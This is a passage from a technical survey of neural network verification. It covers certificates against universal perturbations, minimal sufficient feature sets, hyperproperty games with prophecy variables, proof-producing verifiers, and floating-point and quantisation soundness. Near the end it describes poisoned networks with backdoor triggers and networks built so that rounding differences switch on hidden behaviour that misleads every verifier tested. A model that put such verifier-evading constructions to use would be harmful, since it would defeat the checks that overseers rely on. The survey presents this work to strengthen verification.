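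One way to get such a bound is to check each image separately and count those on which no perturbation works. This is sound but can be far too pessimistic, because it lets the attacker use a different perturbation on each image. In the example with a single pixel, suppose the correct label leads by a margin of 0.6 − t on the first image and t − 0.4 on the second. Each margin can be negative, so separate checks give a bound of zero. But the average of the two margins is 0.1 for every t, so at least one is positive and the network gets at least one image right.

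*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presented the first certificate to use the fact that all the images share the same perturbation, δ. The method computes lower bounds on the margins that are linear in δ. An optimisation program then finds the δ for which these bounds certify the fewest images. The program needs binary variables for the images and labels but none for the neurons, so the number of binary variables does not grow with the network. For one convolutional network and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the method guaranteed an average accuracy of 52% on samples of 100 handwritten digits, compared with 41% when the images were checked separately.

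Zeng and colleagues also extend the result from the sample to the whole population of images. The network and the population determine a worst perturbation δ* before anyone draws the sample. The certified accuracy on the sample cannot exceed the share of sampled images that the bounds certify under δ*, and this share is probably close to the share in the population. Their formula therefore only has to allow for sampling error at δ*, instead of at infinitely many perturbations. At 90% confidence, it subtracts about 11.5 percentage points for a sample of 100 images and 3.5 for 1,000. With 1,000 images, they guaranteed 84.7% accuracy on the population for changes of up to 6/255. This guarantee covers new images from the same source, not every possible input.

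*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) introduced RACoon, a tool that makes the bounds tighter. RACoon uses weighted averages of margins, as in the single-pixel example, and chooses the weights together with the slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU, because a line that is best for one image alone may not be best for the average.

Suresh, Banerjee and Singh then added branch and bound in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*. Their tool also combines results about small groups of images. For example, if no perturbation fools the network on both images of any pair in a group of three, at least two of the three are always classified correctly. The table compares guaranteed accuracies averaged over ten samples of 50 images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ε is the largest allowed change.

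| Network and training | ε | Separate checks with splitting (α,β-CROWN) | Shared perturbation, no splitting (RACoon) | Shared perturbation with splitting (RABBit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, photographs, standard | 1/255 | 62.2% | 45.4% | 65.4% |
| Large, photographs, robust | 2/255 | 61.2% | 54.8% | 63.0% |
| Small, digits, standard | 0.07 | 83.6% | 60.6% | 84.8% |
| Small, digits, robust | 0.15 | 50.4% | 45.8% | 63.4% |

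In these cases, ordinary branch and bound, which ignores the shared perturbation, did better than RACoon, so splitting mattered more than accounting for that perturbation. Doing both gave the best results. RABBit may still fail to prove a true bound, and Suresh and colleagues note that it does not scale to networks trained on very large datasets such as ImageNet.

These guarantees do not cover stickers, because they assume that each pixel changes only slightly, while a sticker can turn a few pixels from black to white. Zeng and colleagues found that for triggers with full contrast, the certified accuracy of poisoned networks looked no different from that of clean ones. They could still identify the target label by training the network to resist attacks and then comparing certified accuracies between labels, but this is a heuristic for detection rather than a proof.

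### Features that settle the answer

A set of features is sufficient for the network's answer on an input x if fixing those features at their values in x guarantees that answer, however the other features vary. The other ∃∀ question from the table in the first section is whether there is a sufficient set with at most k features.

If the other pixels can take any value, a sufficient set of pixels from x is also a trigger. Copying them to the same positions in any other image gives that image the same label as x. A trigger search looks for pixel values at fixed positions, while a search for a sufficient set takes the values from x and looks for positions.

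Researchers often let the other features vary only within a distance ε of x, as in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025). The explanation then depends on ε. If the network is robust to all changes of up to ε around x, even the empty set is sufficient.

A smallest sufficient set is easy to find for a single neuron that adds up weighted features. Each feature can lower the score by a known amount, so the best choice is to fix the features that could lower it most. Hidden layers make the problem much harder. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists is Σ₂-complete for multilayer networks with yes-or-no features.

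Suppose that a network approves a loan when

x₁ + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2) > ½,

where each feature lies between 0 and 1. The first feature is a guarantor, and the others are income, savings and a steady job. An applicant has all four at 1. The guarantor alone is sufficient, because the left side is then at least 1. Income, savings and job together are also sufficient, because the ReLU then contributes 1. If any of these three is missing from the set, the network can reject the application when that feature and the guarantor are both 0.

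The set {2, 3, 4} is therefore minimal, meaning that removing any feature would make it insufficient. But the smallest sufficient set is {1}.

### Finding minimal and smallest sets

Bassan and colleagues describe the standard greedy method for finding a minimal set. It starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. After each removal, a verifier checks whether the remaining set is still sufficient, and the method puts the feature back if it isn't. This requires one verifier query per feature, or 784 for a digit image. The result is minimal because a feature that was necessary in a larger set is still necessary after others have been removed.

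The order of removal determines which minimal set the method finds. In the loan example, if the method tries the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it removes the guarantor first and then keeps the other three. In the reverse order, it removes the job, savings and income and keeps only the guarantor. Both runs make four queries, and neither shows whether a smaller set exists.

The counterexample-guided loop can find a smallest set. If the network rejects some applicant z, every sufficient set must contain a feature in which z differs from the original applicant. The loop always proposes a smallest set that meets all the requirements collected so far:

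1. It proposes the empty set, and the verifier returns (0, 0, 1, 1), so the set must contain feature 1 or 2.
2. It proposes {2}, and the verifier returns (0, 1, 0, 1), so the set must also contain feature 1 or 3.
3. It proposes {1}, which meets both requirements, and the verifier confirms that it is sufficient.

The loop must finish because there are finitely many sets of features, but it may take exponentially many rounds. So practical tools usually settle for minimal sets.

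Even the greedy method is slow on large networks. Bassan and colleagues speed it up by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network returns ranges that contain the original network's outputs, so a set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. A set that is sufficient for the original may not be sufficient for the smaller network, so the method may at first keep unnecessary features. It then gradually enlarges the network and removes features until the set is minimal for the original too. They report much smaller sets and shorter running times than earlier methods based on verification. Heuristic methods usually returned sets that were not sufficient.

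*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing an order by using bounds to discard irrelevant features. The bounds must account for features that vary together. In the loan example, the network still approves the applicant if only the guarantor or only the income varies, but it may reject the applicant if both vary.

The result is minimal only with respect to the bounds, so it may contain features that an exact verifier could remove. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore use adversarial attacks to estimate how far it can be from a truly minimal set. If an attack changes the network's answer by altering only one feature of the set and the features already discarded, that one feature has to stay. They can then pass the set to VeriX+, an earlier tool based on exact verification, to reduce it further. On medium-sized and large networks, FAME found smaller sets than VeriX+ and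 took less time.

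## How are properties of several runs or several agents verified?

Running a network once on an image shows whether a trigger works on that image, but detecting unfairness in loan decisions requires comparing the decisions on two applicants. Fairness is therefore a hyperproperty, a property of several runs. Hyperproperties with only "for all" quantifiers reduce to ordinary verification, but those that require a matching run for every run do not. In a system that acts over time, the defender may have to start building the matching run before the first run is over.

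### Two copies of one network

To verify a universal hyperproperty, one joins copies of the network into a larger network and checks an ordinary property of that larger network. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) add a small network before the copies to produce the inputs to compare, and another after them that returns a nonnegative number if and only if the results are acceptable. Both small networks are built by hand rather than trained, so they express the property exactly.

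Suppose that a higher income should never lower a credit score. The front network takes one applicant and two incomes, and outputs two versions of the applicant, one with the smaller income and one with the larger. The network behind the scoring network subtracts the score for the smaller income from the score for the larger. Boetius and Leue's own version of monotonicity is much stricter because it lets all the other features differ too, so any two applicants with the same income would need the same score.

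To check fairness for an attribute with five values, the front network makes five versions of each applicant and feeds them to five copies of the network being verified. Boetius and Leue consider this notion of fairness too simple, because a network that never receives the attribute passes automatically.

Copying the network makes verification harder. Two copies have twice as many undecided ReLUs as one, which squares the worst-case number of cases in branch and bound. The inputs also range over the whole domain instead of a small region around one image, so the bounds are looser.

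Robustness needs a new definition when it has to cover all inputs. If any two inputs within a distance δ must get the same label, only a classifier that gives every input the same label meets the requirement, because any image can be turned into any other in steps shorter than δ, and the label can't change at any step. Boetius and Leue describe two alternatives, one that limits how much the scores may change and one that allows an extra label meaning "not robust here".

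Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require nearby inputs to get the same label only if the network is confident about at least one of them. They define confidence as the highest probability that the network's softmax layer assigns. They tested networks of up to 50 neurons with the verifier Marabou. For a network that rates credit risks, Marabou proved in about 10 seconds that gender never changes a decision made with confidence above 0.5. For one that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, Marabou took 26 seconds to find a case where ethnicity changed a prediction made with confidence above 0.99. Proving that this never happens with confidence above 0.999 took 171 minutes.

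Marabou requires piecewise linear functions, so these queries use an approximate softmax, and a proof about the approximate network holds for the real one only at a higher confidence threshold. With two labels and the allowed approximation error of 0.005, the threshold rises by 0.01. A proof at 0.999 would then cover only confidences above 1.009, which are impossible, so the last result is meaningful only if the query already allowed for the error. The increase grows with the number of labels, and with ten, a guarantee for confidences above 0.9 would require a proof for the approximate network at a threshold just under 0.4.

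### When a matching run has to exist

For example, a delivery robot picks up a load and leaves a building by the north or south exit. Onlookers see only which exit it uses. Letters always go north and parcels always go south, but confidential loads can go either way. For every run with a confidential load, there is a run without one that uses the same exit, so onlookers can never be sure that the load was confidential.

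Winter and Zimmermann (2025), in *Prophecies all the Way*, describe generalized noninterference, a standard requirement on several runs of the form ∀∀∃. For any two runs, there must be a third with the public inputs and outputs of the first and the secret inputs of the second. The public inputs and outputs of any run are then compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

A feed-forward classifier finishes in one step, so its runs correspond to its inputs and the methods for ∀x ∃z apply. In a system that keeps running, the quantifiers range over infinite sequences of states. The logic HyperLTL expresses such properties by adding quantifiers over runs to linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a single run with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". An algorithm can decide every HyperLTL formula for a system with finitely many states, but a formula with k switches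 between ∀ and ∃ requires k-fold exponential computation. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) describes the complete methods as infeasible in practice.

A method that takes less computation treats checking a ∀∃ formula as a game. At each step, the opponent moves one copy of the system, then the defender moves a second copy. The game continues forever, and the defender wins if the two runs together satisfy the formula. If the defender has a winning strategy, the property holds, because the strategy is a witness function that builds the second run as the first unfolds.

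Such a strategy can also serve as a certificate. *Visualizing Game-Based Certificates for Hyperproperty Verification* (2025) presents HyGaViz, a tool in which the user plays the opponent against a computed strategy. The user can return to earlier positions to see how the strategy responds to other moves.

But the defender can lose even though the property holds. In the robot example, the opponent first picks up a confidential load. The defender has to load letters or parcels in the same round, before the opponent chooses an exit. The opponent then leaves by the south exit if the defender took letters and by the north exit if it took parcels. A matching run exists in both cases, but the defender cannot know in time which one it is.

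### Prophecy variables

The remedy is a prophecy variable, a true-or-false value that the opponent sets at each step to indicate whether a certain statement about the rest of the run will come true. For the robot, the statement could be "this run leaves by the north exit". An opponent who sets the variable wrongly loses, so the defender can rely on it and load letters if it is true and parcels if it is false. Adding prophecy variables doesn't change whether the property holds, because "for all runs" includes the runs on which every prophecy is correct.

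The robot's defender could also have won by waiting one step before choosing a load, but waiting is not always enough. In an example from Winter and Zimmermann, the second run must begin with a signal if and only if the first run contains a signal anywhere. However long the defender waits, a signal may still come later. The defender can win if it is given one prophecy about whether a signal will come.

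No program that reads the first run step by step can produce a witness here. Winter and Zimmermann (2024), in *Tracy, Traces, and Transducers*, explain that such programs can compute only continuous functions, meaning that runs with a long common beginning get answers with a long common beginning. The same limitation kept continuous policies from steering around the obstacle in the road. Winter and Zimmermann prove that an algorithm can decide whether a property has computable witness functions. If it does, simple machines that answer after a bounded delay are enough to compute them.

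Beutner and Finkbeiner had already shown that every true ∀∃ formula has a finite set of prophecies with which the defender wins.

### Hiding moves from the players

With other quantifier orders, the step-by-step game can prove false properties, which is a more serious fault. Suppose a system can show a red or green light at each step, and consider the claim that there is one run whose colour at step three matches every run's colour at step two. This is false because runs differ at step two. But in the game, the defender sees the opponent's colour at step two and copies it at step three, so the defender wins by using information that the ∃∀ order doesn't allow.

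Beutner and Finkbeiner's 2025 method gives each run its own player, who sees only that run and those quantified before it. In a ∀∃∀∃ property, the player who builds the second run sees the first but not the third. The game is decidable because each player sees everything that the earlier players see. Without such an ordering, games in which several players have partial information are undecidable in general.

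The method never proves a false property, whatever the quantifiers. It is also complete for ∃∀ formulas, so one can decide any ∀∃ formula by playing the game for its negation, though games with hidden information are harder to solve. Beutner and Finkbeiner conjecture that suitable prophecies make the method complete for all formulas. Winter and Zimmermann proved completeness for a similar game with prophecies, but their construction needs a costly operation on automata, which the simple ∀∃ game avoids, to keep the prophecies from revealing hidden moves.

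These theorems apply to systems with finitely many states. A neural controller that reads real-valued sensors is not such a system, so verifying it would require either replacing it with a finite model that preserves the property or using a solver for infinite games.

### Learning policies that act as witnesses

Reinforcement learning can search for a witness without a model of the system. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains one policy for each quantified run. The policy for an "exists" run receives the earlier "for all" runs as input, as a witness function would.

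The formula also determines the reward, using a score for how clearly a set of runs satisfies it. For example, "the agents are less than 3 cells apart" scores 3 minus the distance between them. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of two scores.

In one task, a firefighting agent must put out three fires while a medical agent rescues two victims, one of them inside a fire zone. The medical agent may enter a zone only after the fire there is out, and the two agents must stay close enough to communicate. The formula requires that for every run of the firefighter there is a suitable run of the medical agent. On a 3×3 grid, the trained agents rescued both victims after 144 steps on average, compared with 787 for the same learning algorithm with a hand-designed reward. The 144-step average is still far from optimal, since seven moves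 are enough if every move succeeds.

Another task requires two agents to reach their goals without ever occupying the same cell. The table gives average steps and collisions after 1,000 training episodes, including results for agents with a shield that blocks unsafe actions.

| Map | Ordinary learning | With a shield | With HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 steps, 0.19 collisions | 17.4 steps, 0 collisions | 7.6 steps, 0.25 collisions |
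| Pentagon | 36.5 steps, 0.28 collisions | 75.2 steps, 0 collisions | 11.9 steps, 0.53 collisions |
| SUNY | 12.0 steps, 0.01 collisions | 11.5 steps, 0 collisions | 12.5 steps, 0 collisions |
| MIT | 41.3 steps, 0.20 collisions | 33.5 steps, 0 collisions | 23.2 steps, 0 collisions |

HypRL's agents were the fastest on three of the four maps. But on two of those maps they collided more often on average than agents trained without the formula, even though the formula requires that they never collide. The reward encourages safe behaviour but doesn't enforce it. Hsu and colleagues prove that optimal policies maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, but training may not find an optimal policy.

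"For all" also covers less here than in HyperLTL. HypRL trains the firefighter too, so the quantifier ranges only over the runs that the firefighter's policy produces. Without this restriction, the wildfire formula would be false, because the quantifier would include runs where the firefighter stands still and puts out no fires. The medical agent's policy is therefore a witness only for a cooperative firefighter and may fail with one that doesn't cooperate.

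*HyPOLE* extends the method to agents that see only part of their surroundings. At run time, the witness policy can no longer observe the runs it must respond to. A second network therefore learns to predict them from the agent's own observations, but prediction errors can make even a perfect policy choose the wrong action.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested their method, *HyPOLE*, on battles in the video game StarCraft II. On one of the hardest maps, where a small team faces a much larger one, the trained team won up to about 60% of its games. A team trained with the same algorithm and the standard reward won less than 5%. The formula for this map had only "for all" quantifiers and rewarded the team for holding a narrow passage, so the result shows the value of describing a good tactic but is not evidence about alternating quantifiers.

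To turn such policies into proofs, one would have to fix them and verify the resulting universal property with a model of the environment.

### What a group of agents can ensure

Agents may have conflicting goals. A strategic property states that a group of agents can ensure a goal whatever the others do. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses such properties. At each step, there must exist actions for the group that work for all actions of the others, so a property about ten steps can switch between "there exists" and "for all" many times.

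In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020), Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues studied agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network and choose actions with conventional control logic. They limited the number of steps and translated the verification problem into mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear problems where some variables must be whole numbers. Their tool solves these with the commercial solver Gurobi.

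This translation is possible because there are finitely many actions, so each quantifier over them becomes an "or" or an "and". Only the starting state still ranges over a continuum, and a solver can search for a starting state from which the group fails. But the formula grows quickly. If the group and its opponents have two actions each, ten steps produce 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of actions, and the networks have to be evaluated along each of them.

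This simple expansion also gives the group too much information. An agent that relies on its perception has to act the same way in any two states that its network cannot tell apart. The "or" allows a different choice in each of these states, so verification can wrongly conclude that the agent has an ability it lacks. The fault is the same as in the game with coloured lights.

Later work covers more kinds of systems. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) considers agents that are ReLU networks, in environments that can respond in several ways. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers agents with memory. A proof about three agents may not hold for four, so *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) treats the number of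 agents as a parameter and studies systems with arbitrarily many. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) addresses the related problem of finding the strategies. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) argues that methods based on exact solvers, including the 2020 one, cannot handle large networks with many inputs.

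Neuro-symbolic stochastic games add chance. Rui Yan, Gabriel Santos and colleagues studied two opposed agents whose networks sort a continuous environment into finitely many percepts. Their algorithms compute strategies for discounted rewards, which count less the later they arrive. Discounting lets the game continue without a time limit, but it suits safety poorly. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a crash 50 rounds from now has about 0.5% of the weight of a crash now.

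### Properties without a time limit

A proof that copies the system k times does not cover step k + 1. Proving that something bad never happens requires an invariant set, such as one described by a barrier function. To prove that something good eventually happens, one can use a ranking function, which assigns each state a nonnegative number that must fall by a fixed amount at every step until the event occurs.

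In the lane example, the rule u = −x turns an offset x into ½·ReLU(x). Suppose we want to prove that the vehicle always gets within 0.1 of the middle eventually. We can use the distance from the middle, |x|, as the ranking function. An offset to the right is halved at each step, so as long as it is above 0.1, it falls by more than 0.05. An offset to the left becomes zero at once. The distance is at most 1 to begin with and cannot be negative, so the vehicle arrives within 20 steps. (In fact, it needs at most four.) The verifier only has to check a universal property of a single step:

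∀x with 0.1 < |x| ≤ 1: ½·ReLU(x) ≤ |x| − 0.05.

In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Mirco Giacobbe, Daniel Kroening and colleagues train neural networks as ranking functions. For each LTL property, they use an automaton that detects violations. A run violates the property exactly when it can take the automaton through certain marked states infinitely often. The network assigns a number to each pair of system and automaton states. This number must never rise, and it must fall whenever the automaton passes through a marked state. If both conditions hold, no run can violate the property, because the number cannot fall forever. They train the network on sampled runs, then use a solver to check the conditions for every possible step. The method outperformed leading academic and commercial tools on standard hardware designs.

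The systems in these experiments were digital circuits, and the neural network served only as the proof. The properties were universal over runs, since LTL describes each run separately. A ∀∃ hyperproperty would also need a strategy for building the second run, and the ranking function would have to depend on the current states of both runs. Given a strategy and a ranking function, the check is again a universal property of a single step, because the strategy determines how the second run moves.

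## Can the verdict be checked independently, and does it hold for the deployed network?

When a verifier checks a witness function and reports that no counterexample exists, the user has to trust a large program that may contain bugs and that rounds numbers at every step. Some verifiers therefore also produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. But the proof applies to a network computed with exact arithmetic, and the deployed network may behave differently because it rounds numbers.

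### What a complete certificate contains

A certificate for a property with alternating quantifiers must include an object that removes one quantifier, a proof of the remaining universal statement, and the exact network and specification that the object and proof refer to. The kind of object needed depends on the order of the quantifiers and on whether the property is true.

| Claim | Object | What the proof must show |
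|---|---|---|
| ∀x ∃u: φ is true | A witness function π | φ holds for every x when u = π(x) |
| ∀x ∃u: φ is false | A refuting point x₀ | φ fails at x₀ for every u |
| ∃t ∀x: φ is true | A value t₀ | φ holds at t₀ for every x |
| ∃t ∀x: φ is false | A finite list of inputs, or a function from t to x | Every t fails on some input in the list, or on the function's answer |

In the lane example, the list {1, −1} from the counterexample-guided loop is enough to refute the claim that one correction works for every offset.

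The certificate must also specify the model N, the policy, the ranges of x and u, and the goal. Without these details, a reader can't tell what the proof establishes. For example, the policy u = −x is a witness for the goal of 0.5 but not for 0.4.

### Proofs that no counterexample exists

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended the verifier Marabou to write such proofs and knew of no earlier verifier that could. Marabou splits the problem on the signs of ReLU inputs, so the proof is a tree of cases. Each leaf contains linear equations and bounds that have no common solution. By Farkas' lemma, some weighted sum of the equations contradicts the bounds, so the verifier only has to record the weights, called multipliers.

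Take the policy u = −x with a goal of 0.6, and suppose the verifier looks for a next offset y of 0.6 or more. Write r for ReLU(x). In the case x ≥ 0, the leaf contains three equations:

1. x + ½r + u − y = 0 (the model)
2. −x − u = 0 (the policy)
3. x − r = 0 (the active ReLU)

It also contains the bounds 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.6. The multipliers 1, 1 and ½ give

½x − y = 0.

But the left side is at most 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so it can't be zero, and this case contains no counterexample. In the case x ≤ 0, r is zero. Adding the first two equations gives ½r − y = 0, whose left side is at most −0.6. (A second proof has to rule out offsets of −0.6 or less.)

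The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. The checker confirms that the root of the tree matches the original question, that each split covers both signs, and that the weighted sum at each leaf is contradictory. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), checking a leaf with exact fractions takes time proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. The result doesn't depend on any solver's numerical tolerances.

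Verifiers also derive tighter bounds during the search, and the proof must justify these. In the example, x ≤ 1 implies r ≤ 1. With this bound, the sum of the first two equations is at most −0.1 without any split, so the proof needs only one leaf. Multipliers alone can't justify r ≤ 1 because deriving it uses the ReLU, so the proof records this step as a lemma and the checker compares it with a list of permitted rules.

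With the original goal of 0.5, the left side can reach exactly zero, at x = 1, so there is a contradiction only if the leaf's constraint is y > 0.5 rather than y ≥ 0.5. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) proves a version of Farkas' lemma that allows a sum of zero when one of the inequalities is strict.

### How large the proofs are

Marabou found no counterexample for 113 of 180 queries about ACAS Xu networks in the 2022 experiments. The proofs had over 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of them, spread over 16 queries. The SMT solver cvc5 then proved each rejected case in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts on those queries were correct despite the errors in its proofs. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than the original search. However, Marabou simplified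 each query before recording a proof, so the proofs don't cover that step.

Memory became the main limit. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, ran the proof-producing Marabou on the same 180 queries, and it exhausted 16 GB of memory on 57 of them. Most of the stored lemmas were unnecessary. When Marabou kept only the lemmas that a leaf used, directly or through other lemmas, it no longer ran out of memory and solved 151 queries instead of 123. The other 29 reached the five-hour limit.

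A second technique uses the slack in each contradiction. If a leaf's sum is at most −2 with a lemma and still at most −1 without it, the leaf doesn't need the lemma. The table shows averages with both techniques. A proof's size is its number of leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Size before | Size after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s |
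| Safety certificates for controllers | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| Small network with other activations | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| Language classifiers | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

The controller benchmark is the closest to alternating properties, because its networks serve as safety certificates for control systems. They have just 65 to 198 ReLUs, but one of the 12 queries ran out of memory with every method, under a limit of only 2 GB. Isac and colleagues included every benchmark from the verifiers' contest on which the proof-producing Marabou scales reasonably well, so the contest's large image classifiers still lack proofs of this kind.

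Better engineering probably can't keep all proofs short, because if every true universal property of a ReLU network had a polynomial-size proof that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists believe. The same multipliers can still shorten the search. A contradiction at one leaf often rules out other cases for the same reason, and *PICID* (2025) uses the proofs to learn rules that exclude those cases.

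### Can we trust the checker?

Marabou's own checker is an ordinary program, so it could also contain bugs. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) began work on a checker that is itself proven correct. The 2024 paper completed one in the theorem prover Imandra, so the user has to trust Imandra instead of Marabou.

Another approach is to prove the verifier itself correct. Isac and colleagues consider this typically infeasible for a whole verifier, but it can work for a part. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* uses the program verifier Dafny to show that VeRAPAk's engine for splitting regions always finishes and splits them correctly. The proof doesn't cover the routines for proving properties and finding counterexamples, which users can replace.

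Proofs about program code have recently become much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the scale. Similar work could make verifiers and checkers more trustworthy, but these proofs are about program code, not what a network's weights compute.

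### Which network does the proof describe?

Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to the exchange format ONNX and give the exported file to a verifier. A cryptographic hash can show that two files contain the same weights, but not that two programs interpret them the same way. Cordeiro and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that ONNX had no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of what each operation computes. Its documentation described convolution, the basic operation of most image classifiers, in a single sentence with no formula.

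*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists ways in which the exported network can differ from the original. An exporter that records one run may miss a branch that the program takes on other inputs. Two programs may also pad the edges of an image differently. A valid proof that assumes the wrong padding does not apply to the network that the engineer will use.

TorchLean avoids the export by defining the network once in the proof assistant Lean and using that definition for training, execution and verification. Outside tools may compute the bounds, but Lean checks them against the definition before accepting them. The proof does not cover fast code for graphics processors, so users have to trust that this code computes what the definition requires.

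### When computers round

Most verifiers prove statements about real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. The computer rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double precision, which keeps about 16 decimal digits, the 1 is lost when it is added to 2⁵³, so the result is 0. Subtracting first gives 1.

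Rounding can make a true alternating property false. Shrink the lane example by a factor of five, so that offsets and corrections lie in [−0.2, 0.2] and the goal is 0.1. At x = 0.2, the only correction that works is u = −0.2, and over the real numbers it leaves an offset of exactly 0.1. In double precision, adding the terms from left to right gives

0.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.10000000000000003,

which misses the goal. Every other allowed correction leaves at least as large an offset, so this state has no safe action on the computer. If the program adds the correction before the drift, the result is 0.1 and the state is safe again.

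This happens because the property has no margin. If the goal in the original example is 0.6, the best correction leaves a margin of at least 0.1, while rounding changes the result by less than 10⁻¹⁵.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that classifiers also have properties with almost no margin. An image's margin is the smallest lead that its correct label keeps over the others under all allowed changes. The margin is positive for images that the network classifies robustly and negative for images it misclassifies. It varies continuously in between, so some images have a positive margin as close to zero as an attacker likes.

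Jia and Rinard used such images to show that the guarantees of MIPVerify, a complete verifier, can fail for the deployed network. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then used MIPVerify to find the allowed change that came closest to altering the label. They then tried random changes of about 0.0000002 per pixel until the deployed network gave the wrong label. They found failures for five ways of computing convolutions in the software library PyTorch, on networks for handwritten digits and small photographs.

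An attacker who designs the network can make its behaviour depend on numerical precision. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, so the network can use this sum as a switch. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by such differences, and misled every verifier they tested. Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the verifier then analyses the ideal network, where the sum is always 1, instead of the deployed one.

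On parallel hardware, the order of additions can even vary from run to run, so one input can have several possible outputs. Szász and colleagues therefore define a deployed network as safe only if all of these outputs are safe. In the steering question, this adds a quantifier after the action, giving ∀x ∃u ∀z, where z ranges over the possible rounding results. Rounding is then treated as a very small disturbance that occurs after the driver has steered.

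A proof with enough margin can cover every z. Standard error bounds hold for any order of additions, so engineers can subtract them from the margin and check whether any remains. But these bounds grow with the size of the numbers. In single precision, numbers as large as 2²⁴ can cause an error of 1, so a network with such a switch would correctly fail this test. Large ordinary networks might fail it too, because the bounds assume that all rounding errors add up in the worst way.

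### Networks with small integers

Many devices run quantised networks, which replace floating-point numbers with short integers, often 8 bits long. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no number overflows, so Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks as a way to avoid floating-point problems. A verifier still has to analyse the quantised network itself, because changing the precision can change whether a network meets its specification. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner constructed a network for which this happens, and observed similar differences in networks used in practice.

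Rounding to integers turns each ReLU into a step function with many steps, which makes linear programming inefficient. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) instead translates the network into a formula about individual bits. The method fixes values it can work out in advance, uses no more bits per number than necessary and removes repeated calculations. This made verification up to a thousand times faster than with earlier tools for quantised networks.

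They also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard for specifications about bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including the polynomial hierarchy. Their proof encodes Boolean formulas with any number of alternating quantifiers. If k variables follow "for all", a table with at most 2ᵏ entries can describe a witness function for each variable that follows "there exists". One input number with 2ᵏ bits can hold the whole table, and specifying that width takes only about k bits. A single search over inputs can therefore look for all the witness functions at once.

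This result depends on numbers with enormous bit widths, so it doesn't apply to 8-bit networks. Running an 8-bit network on a given input is quick, so the search for a counterexample stays in NP and the safe-action question stays in Π₂. Finite precision also guarantees that the counterexample-guided loop for alternating properties eventually finishes, even for a property with no margin, because states and actions can take only finitely many values.

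### Certifying a hidden model

All the certificates so far require the checker to see the network's weights, which a company may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The company can publish a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and then prove that the network with those weights has a certain property.

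In *Azkaban*, Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) use zero-knowledge proofs to certify both a network's robustness to small input changes and its individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar decisions. They believe no earlier zero-knowledge system could certify robustness of this kind. Their system computes interval bounds on the network's output and proves that it computed them correctly. It handles feed-forward and convolutional networks, and for fairness it is up to a hundred times faster than the best earlier system.

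Rounding also causes errors in zero-knowledge proofs, which work with whole numbers in a finite range and so must represent fractions with limited precision. Das and colleagues found that earlier systems overlooked these errors and could certify false bounds. Azkaban rounds so that the intervals always contain the true values.

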